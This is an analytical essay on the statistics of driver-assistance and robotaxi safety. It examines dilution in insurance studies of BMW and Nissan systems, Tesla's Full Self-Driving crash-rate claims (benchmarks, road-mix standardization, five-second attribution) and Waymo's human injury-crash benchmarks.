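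The share p is a share of crashes, and it is smaller than the share of miles driven with the system on if drivers use the system mainly on safe roads. Cicchino cites figures for 2021 in which interstates had 26 percent of US miles but 10 percent of crashes. A driver who uses the system for half of their interstate miles has it on for 13 percent of all miles, but for about 5 percent of expected crashes. If the system halves crashes while on, total crashes fall by about 2.5 percent. Using the share of miles as p would give 6.5 percent instead. The true p may be even lower, because drivers use these systems less on curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road.

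Under the formula, the total can fall by at most p, which would happen if the system prevented every crash while on. If drivers used Autopilot only on interstates, it could prevent at most about 10 percent of crashes. HLDI found a larger fall, 13 percent, in collision claims for the Model S, even though some of the cars didn't have Autopilot. The comparison is rough, because drivers could use Autopilot on other roads too and Tesla owners may drive on highways more than average. Still, it suggests that Autopark, chance or some other change contributed to the fall.

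The ceiling is even lower for the types of crashes Cicchino studied. Rear-end and unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstates made up 6 percent of all police-reported US crashes in 2021. A system that drivers use half the time on interstates could therefore prevent at most about 3 percent of all police-reported crashes, and automatic braking already prevents some of those.

### Two readings of the BMW result

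Cicchino studied only freeway crashes of the right types, which made p much larger than in HLDI's claims data. She did not know the value of p, but she cites two studies that measured use on limited-access roads. Drivers testing Volvo's system had it on for an average of 8 to 20 percent of their miles, depending on the version, and individual drivers ranged from 0.2 to 65 percent. Owners who used General Motors' Super Cruise had it on for an average of 40 percent of the miles where it was available, but 28 percent of the cars with Super Cruise were never driven with it on.

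If we know p, we can solve the formula for R:

R = 1 − (1 − fleet-wide ratio) ÷ p.

Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the fleet-wide ratio. The next table applies this to the BMW ratio of 0.89 and to both ends of its confidence interval. The true value of R cannot be below zero, since a system can't prevent more crashes than would have happened without it.

| Share of expected crashes with the system on (p) | Estimate of R | Range |
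| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.68 to 1.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.20 to 1.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | below 0 to 1.85 |
| 0.1 | below 0 | below 0 to 2.70 |

If drivers had Driving Assistant Plus on for a fifth of the expected crashes, Cicchino's result is compatible with a system that prevents all of those crashes, one that has no effect, and one that raises the crash rate by 85 percent. A system that halves crashes while it is on would produce a fleet-wide ratio of 0.90, which is almost exactly what she found, but a ratio of 1.00 is also well inside the interval. An estimate of 0.90 would need six or seven times as much data to be statistically significant.

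More data would not remove the uncertainty about p. Even if we knew the fleet-wide ratio was exactly 0.95, R would be 0.50 if p were 0.1 and 0.83 if p were 0.3.

Dilution is therefore a legitimate objection to the claim that BMW's system does nothing, but it is not evidence that the system works, because it hides harm as much as it hides benefit. Cicchino cites studies in which drivers using partial automation looked away from the road more often and for longer. Those studies do not give a crash rate, but they are a reason not to assume that R is below 1.

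### Nissan's lower crash rates on slow roads

The two readings lead to different predictions when p changes. If a system works but limited use dilutes its effect, the fleet-wide ratio should be furthest below 1 where drivers use the system most, and close to 1 on slow roads, where they hardly use it.

The Rogue results do not fit that pattern. Cars with ProPILOT had 26 percent fewer rear-end crashes on freeways but 43 percent fewer on slow roads, where the system's lane centering works only behind another vehicle. Epidemiologists use the term "negative control" for this kind of comparison, in which the factor being studied should have no effect. If a difference appears anyway, it suggests that something else about the cars or their owners is responsible. Cicchino writes that it would have been easy to credit ProPILOT with preventing crashes if she had looked only at freeways.

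Headlights may partly explain the difference. Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have headlights that IIHS rates "acceptable" instead of "poor", and their advantage in lane-departure crashes on freeways was largest in the dark, at 43 percent. But other IIHS research found that acceptable headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15 percent compared with poor ones. Headlights also should not matter much for rear-end crashes, since the car in front has its own lights. The people who chose the option may simply have been more careful drivers.

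We can use the slow-road ratio as an estimate of these other differences and divide the freeway ratio by it. This gives 0.74 / 0.57 = 1.30 for rear-end crashes and 0.75 / 0.69 = 1.09 for lane departures. Both results are above 1, so neither shows a benefit from ProPILOT. But the confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.8 to 2.0 and 0.7 to 1.6 if we treat the freeway and slow-road estimates as independent, so a modest benefit is still possible.

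The mileage data weaken this check, because Cicchino could not separate miles by type of road. If ProPILOT owners drive a larger share of their miles on freeways than other Rogue owners do, they would have more freeway crashes and fewer slow-road crashes per total mile, even if the system did nothing. This would hide some of any real benefit on freeways and create a false one on slow roads. But it could explain the whole 43 percent difference in rear-end crashes only if the share of miles driven on slow roads were 43 percent smaller for ProPILOT owners than for other Rogue owners, which seems unlikely.

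### Automatic braking, which is normally on

Automatic emergency braking intervenes only when a crash is imminent, and most drivers leave it on all the time, so a car that has it almost always has it active. In Cicchino's data, Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic braking had 49 percent fewer rear-end crashes on freeways than Rogues without them. If these systems were on for 95 percent of the crashes expected without them, the reduction while they were on would be 52 percent, so missing data on use barely changes the estimate.

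However, in HLDI's claims data, the same features on the same model reduced property damage claims by only 8 percent. Here the outcome category dilutes the effect, because claims include many crashes that automatic braking cannot prevent. The formula still works if p is the share of claims that come from preventable crashes. If the features halve those crashes, a p of 0.16 would produce the 8 percent reduction.

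HLDI's December 2025 study of Mazdas covers more than 11 million insured vehicle years. Cars with basic automatic braking and collision warning had 13 percent fewer property damage claims. Cars with the newest and largest bundle of features, which included automatic braking in reverse, had 39 percent fewer. These bundles contain adaptive cruise control but not lane centering, so the study does not test partial automation. HLDI notes that if many drivers turned the features off, its figures may understate how well they work.

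Nonuse explains another Mazda result less well. Mazdas that display speed limits and warn drivers who exceed them had no significant reduction in claims of any type. HLDI points out that most drivers with the feature turn off the audible warning, which could explain the lack of a benefit. But these cars also had 6 percent more property damage claims, a statistically significant increase. A feature that drivers ignore should not change the claim rate, so the increase must come from something else, such as chance or differences between buyers.

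### When the effect of fitting is the right number

An insurer usually sets a premium without knowing how often the driver will use each feature, so it looks at how much cars with the feature cost in claims, including those whose owners never switch it on. *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs* (Moore, 2026) gives an example for a bundle of driver assistance features on cars from model years 2017–22. Equipped cars had almost 40 percent fewer property damage claims. Their average claim cost 15 percent more, because the features prevent many minor crashes and leave a larger share of serious ones, but the total cost was still almost 30 percent lower.

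A regulator who can require carmakers to fit partial automation, but can't require drivers to use it, also needs to know the effect of fitting it. That effect includes any harm from drivers who pay less attention while the system is on. In this respect it is like the result of an intention-to-treat analysis, but nobody assigned the cars at random, and the Rogue results show how much buyers or their cars can differ.

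A driver deciding whether to switch the system on needs to know R instead. So does anyone applying these results to newer cars, because the BMW and Nissan systems were early designs and drivers may use later ones more. If driving with the system on rose from 20 to 60 percent of expected freeway crashes, a system that halves crashes while on would lower the freeway total by 30 percent instead of 10. A system that raises the crash rate by half while on would increase the total by 30 percent.

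Estimating R requires records of when the system was on, and Cicchino recommends studies that use them. She cites one that found Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions. Hard braking is a surrogate outcome, measured in place of crashes, and drivers may also brake less because they have stopped paying attention.

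## Tesla's crash rates for Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla has the records that the insurance studies lacked, because its cars log when their driver-assistance software is on. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route on city streets as well as highways, while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla claims that cars on FSD travel seven to ten times as far between serious crashes as the average US vehicle. The crash rate on FSD is about half that of Teslas that people drive themselves on the same classes of road. These results differ mostly because they compare FSD with different groups of vehicles. The second result depends on where drivers use FSD and which crashes Tesla attributes to it.

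### Claims from July 2025 to November 2026

Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors in July 2025 that a car on FSD was "10x safer", and the company's chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the claim that November. Reuters investigated Tesla's statistics in May 2026 and reported that the figure combined FSD with Autopilot, the simpler system meant for highways. Nedelea (2025) pointed out in *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* that the multiple had already fallen to nine by October 2025.

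In November 2025 Tesla took Autopilot out of the calculation and claimed seven times fewer "major collisions" for FSD alone. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. Musk showed shareholders a chart with the same result expressed as "85% less crashes".

The safety advantage Tesla claims has since grown. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, Tesla's North American count in February 2026 was 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million miles. Electrek reports that Tesla's figure for the average US driver was one per 660,000 miles, a rate about eight times as high. The newsletter writer Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, put Tesla's claim at nine times fewer collisions in November 2026.

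In the *Article 39* dashboard it prepared for European regulators, Tesla makes a more modest comparison between FSD and manually driven Teslas. It reports 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions with FSD, depending on the class of road.

### Airbag crashes against tow-away crashes

Tesla calculates its multiples by dividing an estimated crash rate for all US vehicles by its own rate. Tesla's rate covers crashes that set off a restraint, such as an airbag, while the US rate covers crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow truck. The US rate therefore covers a much broader range of crashes, since a car with a broken wheel may need towing after an impact too mild to fire an airbag.

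The federal data also include airbag deployments, so Tesla could have compared the same type of crash for its cars and other vehicles. Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan and former NHTSA statistician, made that comparison for Reuters and found that Teslas on FSD or Autopilot travelled about three times as far between airbag crashes as other vehicles, instead of ten times. Two other traffic-safety researchers checked his calculation.

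If US vehicles have 3.3 tow-away crashes for every airbag crash, the mismatch makes a threefold difference look tenfold. Tesla kept the tow-away benchmark when it moved to the sevenfold claim. Dividing seven by 3.3 would leave about a twofold difference, but this is a rough estimate because Benedetti's correction applies to the older figures.

Tesla says on its safety page that it chose the tow-away data because the alternatives fit worse. One federal database covers only fatal crashes, and another covers mostly crashes that damaged property but hurt nobody. But Tesla also counted every vehicle in the tow-away crashes, which widens the mismatch. If a pickup and a sedan collide and only the pickup needs towing, the US benchmark goes up by two. If the sedan were a Tesla and its airbags did not deploy, Tesla's own count would not go up.

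The average Tesla is also newer than the average US vehicle (4.1 years old versus 12.8, according to Reuters), and newer cars of most brands have features that reduce crashes, such as automatic emergency braking.

Age cannot account for everything, however. *New Tesla FSD safety data*, by Carnegie Mellon engineering professor Phil Koopman, examines Tesla's figures for its oldest cars, from before 2014, which have neither FSD nor modern safety features. Away from highways, these cars went 776,000 miles per major collision, compared with 505,000 in Tesla's figure for the average US vehicle, which is about as old. This comparison is a negative control, and it fails because the older Teslas have an advantage of about 50 percent that FSD and modern safety features cannot explain. Their owners may drive more carefully or in safer places, or the difference may come from mismatched outcome categories.

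### A US highway rate built from Tesla's own fleet

Tesla also compares FSD with the US average separately on highways and on other roads. The federal data do not divide crashes and miles in a way that matches Tesla's, so Tesla estimated the US highway crash rate using data from its own cars. It divided the highway crash rate of manually driven Teslas by their overall crash rate, then multiplied the US average by the result.

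In the dashboard's 2025 figures, manually driven Teslas had 0.51 major collisions per million miles overall and 0.21 on highways, so their highway rate was 0.42 times their overall rate. The overall US rate of one collision per 660,000 miles is 1.52 per million, and multiplying it by 0.42 gives an estimated US highway rate of 0.64. FSD's highway rate of 0.12 is 5.4 times lower.

That 5.4 is the product of two ratios. Manually driven Teslas crash 1.8 times as often on highways as Teslas on FSD, and the US average crash rate for all roads is 3.0 times the rate for manually driven Teslas. The calculation uses no data on how often other vehicles crash on highways.

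Tesla estimated the US rate of minor collisions similarly, from the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own cars. It therefore claimed seven times fewer minor collisions than the US average without counting minor collisions in other vehicles.

Tesla defends the method by pointing to its fleet of more than three million cars across every US state. It acknowledges that the US estimate may be too high or too low, but its main reply is that the estimate only reinforces a better comparison, between FSD and manual driving in the same fleet.

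### FSD and manual driving in the same fleet

The within-fleet comparison removes several of these problems. The same sensors detect crashes whether FSD is on or off, the outcome category is the same, and Tesla records the miles for both. This table gives the dashboard's major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. The manual group is Teslas with active safety features such as automatic braking.

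| Road class | FSD: collisions / million miles | Rate | Manual: collisions / million miles | Rate | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 142 / 1,206 | 0.118 | 2,430 / 11,409 | 0.213 | 0.55 |
| Arterial | 29 / 201 | 0.144 | 1,153 / 2,511 | 0.459 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 162 / 423 | 0.383 | 6,275 / 8,258 | 0.760 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 49 / 82 | 0.597 | 2,810 / 2,812 | 0.999 | 0.60 |
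| All | 382 / 1,912 | 0.200 | 12,668 / 24,990 | 0.507 | 0.39 |

(Arterials are main roads for through traffic, urban collectors are busy streets within a settlement, and local access roads are the small streets at either end of a trip.)

In the bottom row, the rate of major collisions is 61 percent lower with FSD than with manual driving. But 63 percent of FSD miles were on highways, against 46 percent of manual miles, and highways are the safest type of road for both. That mix alone would give FSD a lower overall rate, even if FSD made no difference on any road.

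Standardization removes this distortion by giving both groups the same mix of roads. The analyst multiplies the manual crash rate for each road class by the number of miles FSD drove there:

- Highway: 1,206 × 0.213 = 257
- Arterial: 201 × 0.459 = 92
- Urban collector: 423 × 0.760 = 321
- Local access: 82 × 0.999 = 82

Manual driving at its usual rates would therefore have produced about 752 major collisions over the roads that FSD drove. FSD had 382, so the standardized ratio is 0.51, a reduction of 49 percent. Applying FSD's rates to the manual mix of roads instead gives a ratio of 0.52. The 0.51 estimate has an uncertainty range of about 0.46 to 0.56 from chance alone.

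We can use this result to split the multiple in Tesla's advertising into parts. The first line below uses Tesla's estimate for the average US vehicle, and the others come from the dashboard.

| Driving | Miles per major collision | Times the line above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average US vehicle | 0.66 million | – |
| Tesla, manual | 1.97 million | 3.0 |
| Tesla, manual, on FSD's mix of roads | 2.54 million | 1.3 |
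| Tesla on FSD | 5.01 million | 2.0 |

The three steps multiply to a 7.6-fold difference, and FSD could explain only the last step. The threefold step is the difference between Teslas that people drive themselves and other vehicles, and it includes the effects of the tow-truck mismatch and the age of the cars.

The same correction reduces the safety advantage Tesla more recently claimed in Europe. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, gives the counts for customers in five countries up to August 24, 2026, and says Reuters verified them. FSD had 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres and manually driven Teslas had 627 in 1,296 million, which Tesla presents as 4.1 times fewer. On highways, FSD had 3 collisions in 65.5 million kilometres and manual driving had 137 in 578.1 million. On other roads, FSD had 9 in 36.6 million and manual driving had 490 in 717.6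 million.

At manual collision rates, driving on FSD's mix of roads would have led to about 40 collisions. FSD had 12, so the manual rate is 3.4 times FSD's after standardizing for road mix. With so few collisions, chance alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 1.9 to 6.5. Tesla's uncorrected ratio in July, based on 65 million kilometres of data, was 5.2.

These European collisions are probably not all major, because the manual rate of 0.48 per million kilometres is 2.7 times the rate of major collisions that the dashboard lists for manually driven Teslas across Europe in 2025. The European ratio may therefore cover milder collisions than the North American one.

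### Differences within a road class

Standardizing by road class cannot correct for differences between trips on the same kind of road. Tesla says it cannot adjust its fleet data for traffic density, weather and road surface, time of day and lighting, or the complexity of the driving, such as unprotected turns and construction zones. Drivers choose when to turn FSD on, so all of these can cause confounding by indication. Koopman mentions reports that FSD turns off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. Because of these limits, the dashboard describes its results as observational associations, not causal estimates, although Tesla calls the improvement "clear and undeniable" on its public safety page.

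In a simple model, drivers would have to be extremely selective about when they use FSD to produce the whole difference. Suppose 30 percent of manual miles on each class of road are in hard conditions, such as rain or heavy traffic, and the crash rate in those miles is five times the rate in easy ones. If only 3 percent of FSD miles were in hard conditions, the ratio of FSD's crash rate to the manual rate would be 0.51 even if FSD had no effect.

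If hard conditions only tripled the crash rate, switching FSD off in them could lower the ratio no further than 0.63, even if drivers always did it. If 15 percent of FSD miles were still driven in those conditions, drivers' choices about when to use FSD would by themselves produce a ratio of 0.81. FSD and everything else would then account for the remaining factor of about 0.63.

A fair comparison also requires similar cars and drivers in both groups. The FSD figures cover only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer onboard computer. The manual group is evidently much broader, since its 25 billion miles in ten months match the rate of 30 billion a year that Tesla gives for its whole US fleet. People who pay for FSD may also differ from other Tesla owners in age, income or where they live.

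Crash rates can vary widely within a fleet even without FSD. On highways, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 45 percent fewer major collisions per mile in Europe than in North America. Tesla attributes a reduction of the same size to FSD when comparing it with manual driving on North American highways. Conditions differ more between the two continents than between two trips in Ohio, but the European and North American crash rates differed even though the cars, sensors and nominal class of road were the same.

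Another Tesla study uses a better control group. It covers lane changes in late 2025, and both groups consist of Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. On highways, FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes and manual driving had 528 in 106 million, so the collision rate was 99 percent lower with FSD.

That is hard to reconcile with the 52 percent reduction in minor collisions that the dashboard shows for all highway driving. People may change lanes themselves when a gap is tight or an exit is close, and leave the easy changes to FSD. Tesla's description of the study also does not mention any rule for collisions just after a driver takes over. If those count as manual driving, a collision that began with a failed FSD lane change could be left out of FSD's total.

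The trend over time is better evidence for Tesla. Between 2024 and 2025, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 40 to 43 percent on each of the three non-highway classes, while manual rates on those roads changed much less. On highways, FSD's rate rose by 17 percent, which is well within chance. The same standardization for 2024 gives 106 FSD collisions where manual driving would have had 158, a ratio of 0.67, compared with 0.51 in 2025. Tesla released a major new version of FSD at the end of 2024. Selective use could explain the improvement only if drivers became more selective about when they used FSD, or if those who started using it during the year were safer drivers. That is possible, because FSD mileage grew about four and a half times.

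Tesla can reasonably reply to its critics that FSD has a lower rate on every class of road, for minor as well as major collisions, and that both groups are measured with the same equipment. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, also spent several months auditing the data with the company. Koopman's comparison of FSD on and off, from Tesla's November 2025 figures, shows a 1.8-fold difference, but he concludes that FSD might or might not turn out to be more dangerous in comparable conditions. A real reduction seems more likely to me than an increase only if Tesla also attributes crashes correctly.

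### Five seconds or thirty

Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA uses 30 seconds in its Standing General Order, the crash-reporting rule it introduced in 2021. If a driver switches FSD off and crashes 12 seconds later, it can count as a driver-assistance crash under NHTSA's order, while Tesla counts it as manual driving in its safety figures.

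The choice of attribution window matters because drivers often take over when something is going wrong. If the driver takes over and avoids a crash, there is no crash to count against FSD. Tesla counts a crash that happens more than five seconds after the takeover under manual driving.

A tipping-point analysis shows how many such crashes would erase FSD's advantage. On highways, moving x collisions from manual driving to FSD makes the rates equal when

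(142 + x) ÷ 1,206 = (2,430 − x) ÷ 11,409,

which gives an x of about 104. That is 4.3 percent of the manual highway collisions. Moving about 70 would be enough to make the remaining difference statistically insignificant. The table repeats the calculation for each class of road.

| Road class | Collisions to move | Share of manual collisions | Increase in FSD collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
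| Highway | 104 | 4.3% | 73% |
| Arterial | 59 | 5.1% | 203% |
| Urban collector | 151 | 2.4% | 93% |
| Local access | 32 | 1.1% | 66% |

The shares of manual collisions are small because people drove 13 times as many miles manually as on FSD. The last column is a better guide to plausibility. On highways, Tesla would have to be missing about three FSD collisions for every four it counts.

The real number is unknown, but a rough calculation can help judge whether 104 is realistic. Suppose drivers switch FSD off once every 20 highway miles, then drive manually at 60 mph. The period from 5 to 30 seconds after each switch-off adds up to about 25 million miles in the 2025 data. At the ordinary manual crash rate, those miles would include about five major collisions by coincidence. For the total to reach 104, driving in that period would have to be about 19 times as dangerous as ordinary manual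 driving. It may well be more dangerous, since trouble is one reason drivers take over, but 19 times is a large increase.

Older evidence comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes in which drivers seem to have switched off the steering without realising it. Of these, 43 happened less than five seconds later. Even if the other 12 all happened after five seconds, and FSD's highway crashes followed the same pattern, the correct count would be about 182 instead of 142. The ratio would rise from 0.55 to 0.72, which would still favour FSD.

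However, NHTSA examined 109 crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something ahead, and found that in 59 of them an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Dangerous situations can therefore last longer than Tesla's window.

A 30-second window has the opposite weakness, because it includes crashes that the software did not influence. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them because Autopilot was not in use, another vehicle was at fault, or the data were too poor to tell.

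Even when FSD was on, it can be hard to tell whether it caused a crash. In June 2026 a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a person inside. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal crash investigators, the driver had engaged FSD but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A rule based only on when FSD was last on could count that crash against FSD.

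Tesla could settle much of this by publishing its collision counts for several windows, such as 0, 5, 10 and 30 seconds. If the ratio barely changed, the choice of five seconds would not matter.

### Crashes missing from the telemetry

Tesla can only count the crashes it learns about. According to NHTSA's 2024 findings, a car reports a crash automatically if it has a cellular connection and the impact has not damaged its antenna. The agency found crashes on Autopilot, some of them severe, that Tesla's telemetry had missed. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it received no data because the car was too badly damaged.

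These gaps affect Tesla's two comparisons differently. The US benchmark comes from police-reported crashes, not telemetry, so every crash Tesla misses makes its cars look safer relative to other vehicles. Within the fleet, missing crashes distort the ratio only if Tesla misses different shares of FSD and manual crashes. For example, if telemetry missed 5 percent of manual highway crashes and 15 percent of FSD ones, the true highway ratio would be 0.62 instead of 0.55.

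A crash that reaches Tesla without a correct record of FSD use distorts the comparison more, because it may be counted in the manual group. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD on. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it investigated. Tesla's audit with RDW included checks of whether FSD was on, but the company has not shown how many records the audit changed.

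The outcome categories also leave out some serious harm. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Tesla's category of minor collisions is wider, but it still requires the car's speed to change by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If an 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the car slows by only about 2 km/h. Such a crash could be fatal, but it would appear in neither category unless the impact also set off a restraint. The categories miss the same crashes in manual driving, but the ratios still provide little evidence about whether FSD is better or worse than people at avoiding pedestrians.

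### A crash rate for the driver and the software together

Even perfect records would measure only the combined safety of FSD and the driver supervising it. Suppose the software makes a mistake that would cause a major collision every 100,000 miles, and drivers catch 98 percent of these mistakes. There would then be one collision per 5 million miles, about the rate in Tesla's data. The rate would be the same if the software made such a mistake every million miles and drivers caught 80 percent of them. Without a driver, however, the first version would have ten times as many major collisions as the second.

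Tesla's European tests give some idea of how often drivers intervene. Trained drivers took FSD along deliberately difficult routes through six cities, and a test counted as failed if the driver had to intervene for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. Tesla emphasises that there were no safety-critical events and that FSD passed about 99 percent of roughly 233,000 tests. But the roughly 2,270 failures occurred over about 23,000 kilometres, or one every 10 kilometres if each was a separate intervention. Drivers intervened at 7 percent of stop signs and 2.5 percent of traffic lights.

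The combined rate is the right one for someone deciding whether to turn FSD on, as long as they supervise as closely as the drivers in the data. It does not support Musk's remark, at the shareholder meeting where he showed the 85 percent chart, that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text and drive. Drivers who text would catch a smaller share of the software's mistakes. In the example above, if that share fell from 98 to 90 percent, collisions would be five times as frequent with the same software.

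### What regulators can check

The Standing General Order still does not require companies to report miles, so outsiders cannot calculate FSD's crash rate from it. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticised this in a letter to NHTSA on June 16, 2026 (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They repeated the objections to the tow-away benchmark, the age of the cars, the five-second window and the gaps in telemetry. They also asked NHTSA to make companies disclose mileage, road type, operating conditions and the data behind any public safety claim, and to answer questions about Tesla's figures by July 6. NHTSA has described the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies.

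A rise in crash counts is hard to interpret without mileage data. The newsletter Motorhead counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in NHTSA's data for January to September 2026, 536 on highways and 414 elsewhere. The highway count rose 160 percent in a year and the other count rose 186 percent. Motorhead concludes that FSD has become less safe, but the counts may include Autopilot crashes, and FSD use was also growing fast. Electrek reports that daily FSD mileage doubled between January and late April.

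The mix of roads also changed. According to Motorhead, the non-highway share of FSD miles in Tesla's reports rose from 36 to 42 percent between November 2025 and October 2026. At FSD's 2025 crash rates for each road type, that shift alone would raise the overall rate by about 7 percent. Standardizing by road type would remove this effect, so it can correct comparisons that are unfair to Tesla as well as those that unfairly favour it.

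Tesla also redacts much of what it reports. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two fatal crashes in October 2025 in which Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes and other vehicles hit them. Tesla confirmed in its reports that a driver-assistance system was on, but redacted the crash narrative and the software version as confidential business information. According to the senators, no other company routinely does this.

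When Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims, the agency referred Reuters to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment and has taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

European regulators have seen more of the data. RDW approved FSD for the Netherlands in April 2026 but kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request, according to Popa. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the population. France rejected the system in its current form in July, while Germany's transport minister backed it in October, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). In late November, after the vote was postponed again, there were 12 member states in favour, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*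 (Prior, 2026). The vote may now take place on December 15, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group. Tesla has renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe.

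## Waymo's injury-crash rates: known exposure, disputed benchmark

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles through June 2026. The software drove all of those miles with nobody behind the wheel, so Waymo does not need an attribution window like the one Tesla uses for Full Self-Driving. The dispute is mostly about how often people would have crashed on the same streets. Zipper (2026) collected the main objections for Bloomberg in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*.

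### What Waymo counts

Waymo counts crashes using the reports it must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. A crash counts as "any injury" if anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo, allegedly suffered even a minor injury, regardless of fault. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police data do not count such vehicles either.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Benchmark raised for unreported crashes? |
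| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | Yes |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | No |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | No |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | No |

The first row represents about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected at the benchmark rate. The last row represents only three crashes, compared with about 58 expected, so chance alone leaves the reduction uncertain within a range of roughly 85 to 99 percent.

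Insurance claims show similar reductions. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than for human-driven cars. Compared only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so the age of the average car explains little of the difference. But these are liability claims, which favour a car that other drivers hit more often than it hits them.

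### Building a human benchmark

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, since its comparison covers surface streets.

It then counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done as well as they did, but would look twice as bad against a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles. For the United States in 2022, counting vehicles instead of crashes raises the police-reported rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.

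Next, Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8, but if Waymo does 70 percent of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot make the same adjustment for time of day, even though it has found that crash rates are higher late at night.

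The benchmark also includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones, so it describes how people drive on average, not how well a sober, attentive person could drive. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

### Crashes that nobody reported

NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police. On that estimate, the full rate is the police-recorded rate divided by 0.68, or 1.47 times as high. Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury, so without this correction, its complete count would be compared with a benchmark that omits unreported crashes.

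Only the any-injury comparison includes this correction. Removing it lowers the benchmark from 3.77 to 2.56 crashes per million miles and the expected number of crashes from 1,024 to about 696. Waymo's 183 crashes are then 74 percent fewer than expected, rather than 82 percent fewer.

The 32 percent is a national estimate based on crash reports, insurance data and a phone survey, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may vary by city. But the share can't be less than zero, so an error in it can't bring the reduction below 74 percent.

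In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed the robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, rather than adjusting the human rate. They read the crash narratives that several companies had filed for 2021 to 2024 and judged only 22 percent of 736 crashes to be possibly reportable. That left 64 crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas. Waymo also had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile.

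The 81 percent reduction is very close to Waymo's 82 percent, but the match partly depends on how strictly the IIHS researchers judged whether a crash would have been reported to the police. For example, they assumed that nobody would have called the police if someone complained of pain but left the scene. Across all companies, they discarded 34 of the 75 crashes with a known injury, or 45 percent. Discarding 32 percent, to match NHTSA's estimate, would lower the reduction to about 77 percent. The researchers also did not know the severity of seven of Waymo's 64 crashes. If all seven injured someone, the reduction is 72 percent.

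### The San Francisco benchmark

Geographic weighting can change the result more than the correction for unreported crashes does. This table compares the two sources' human injury-crash rates per million miles, with that correction removed from Waymo's rates.

| Area | Waymo's benchmark, uncorrected | Teoh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.75 |
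| Austin | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The sources nearly agree on Phoenix and Los Angeles, but for San Francisco Waymo's figure is three and a half times as high. San Francisco also has a large influence on the total, because the area accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles and 54 percent of the injury crashes expected under the benchmark.

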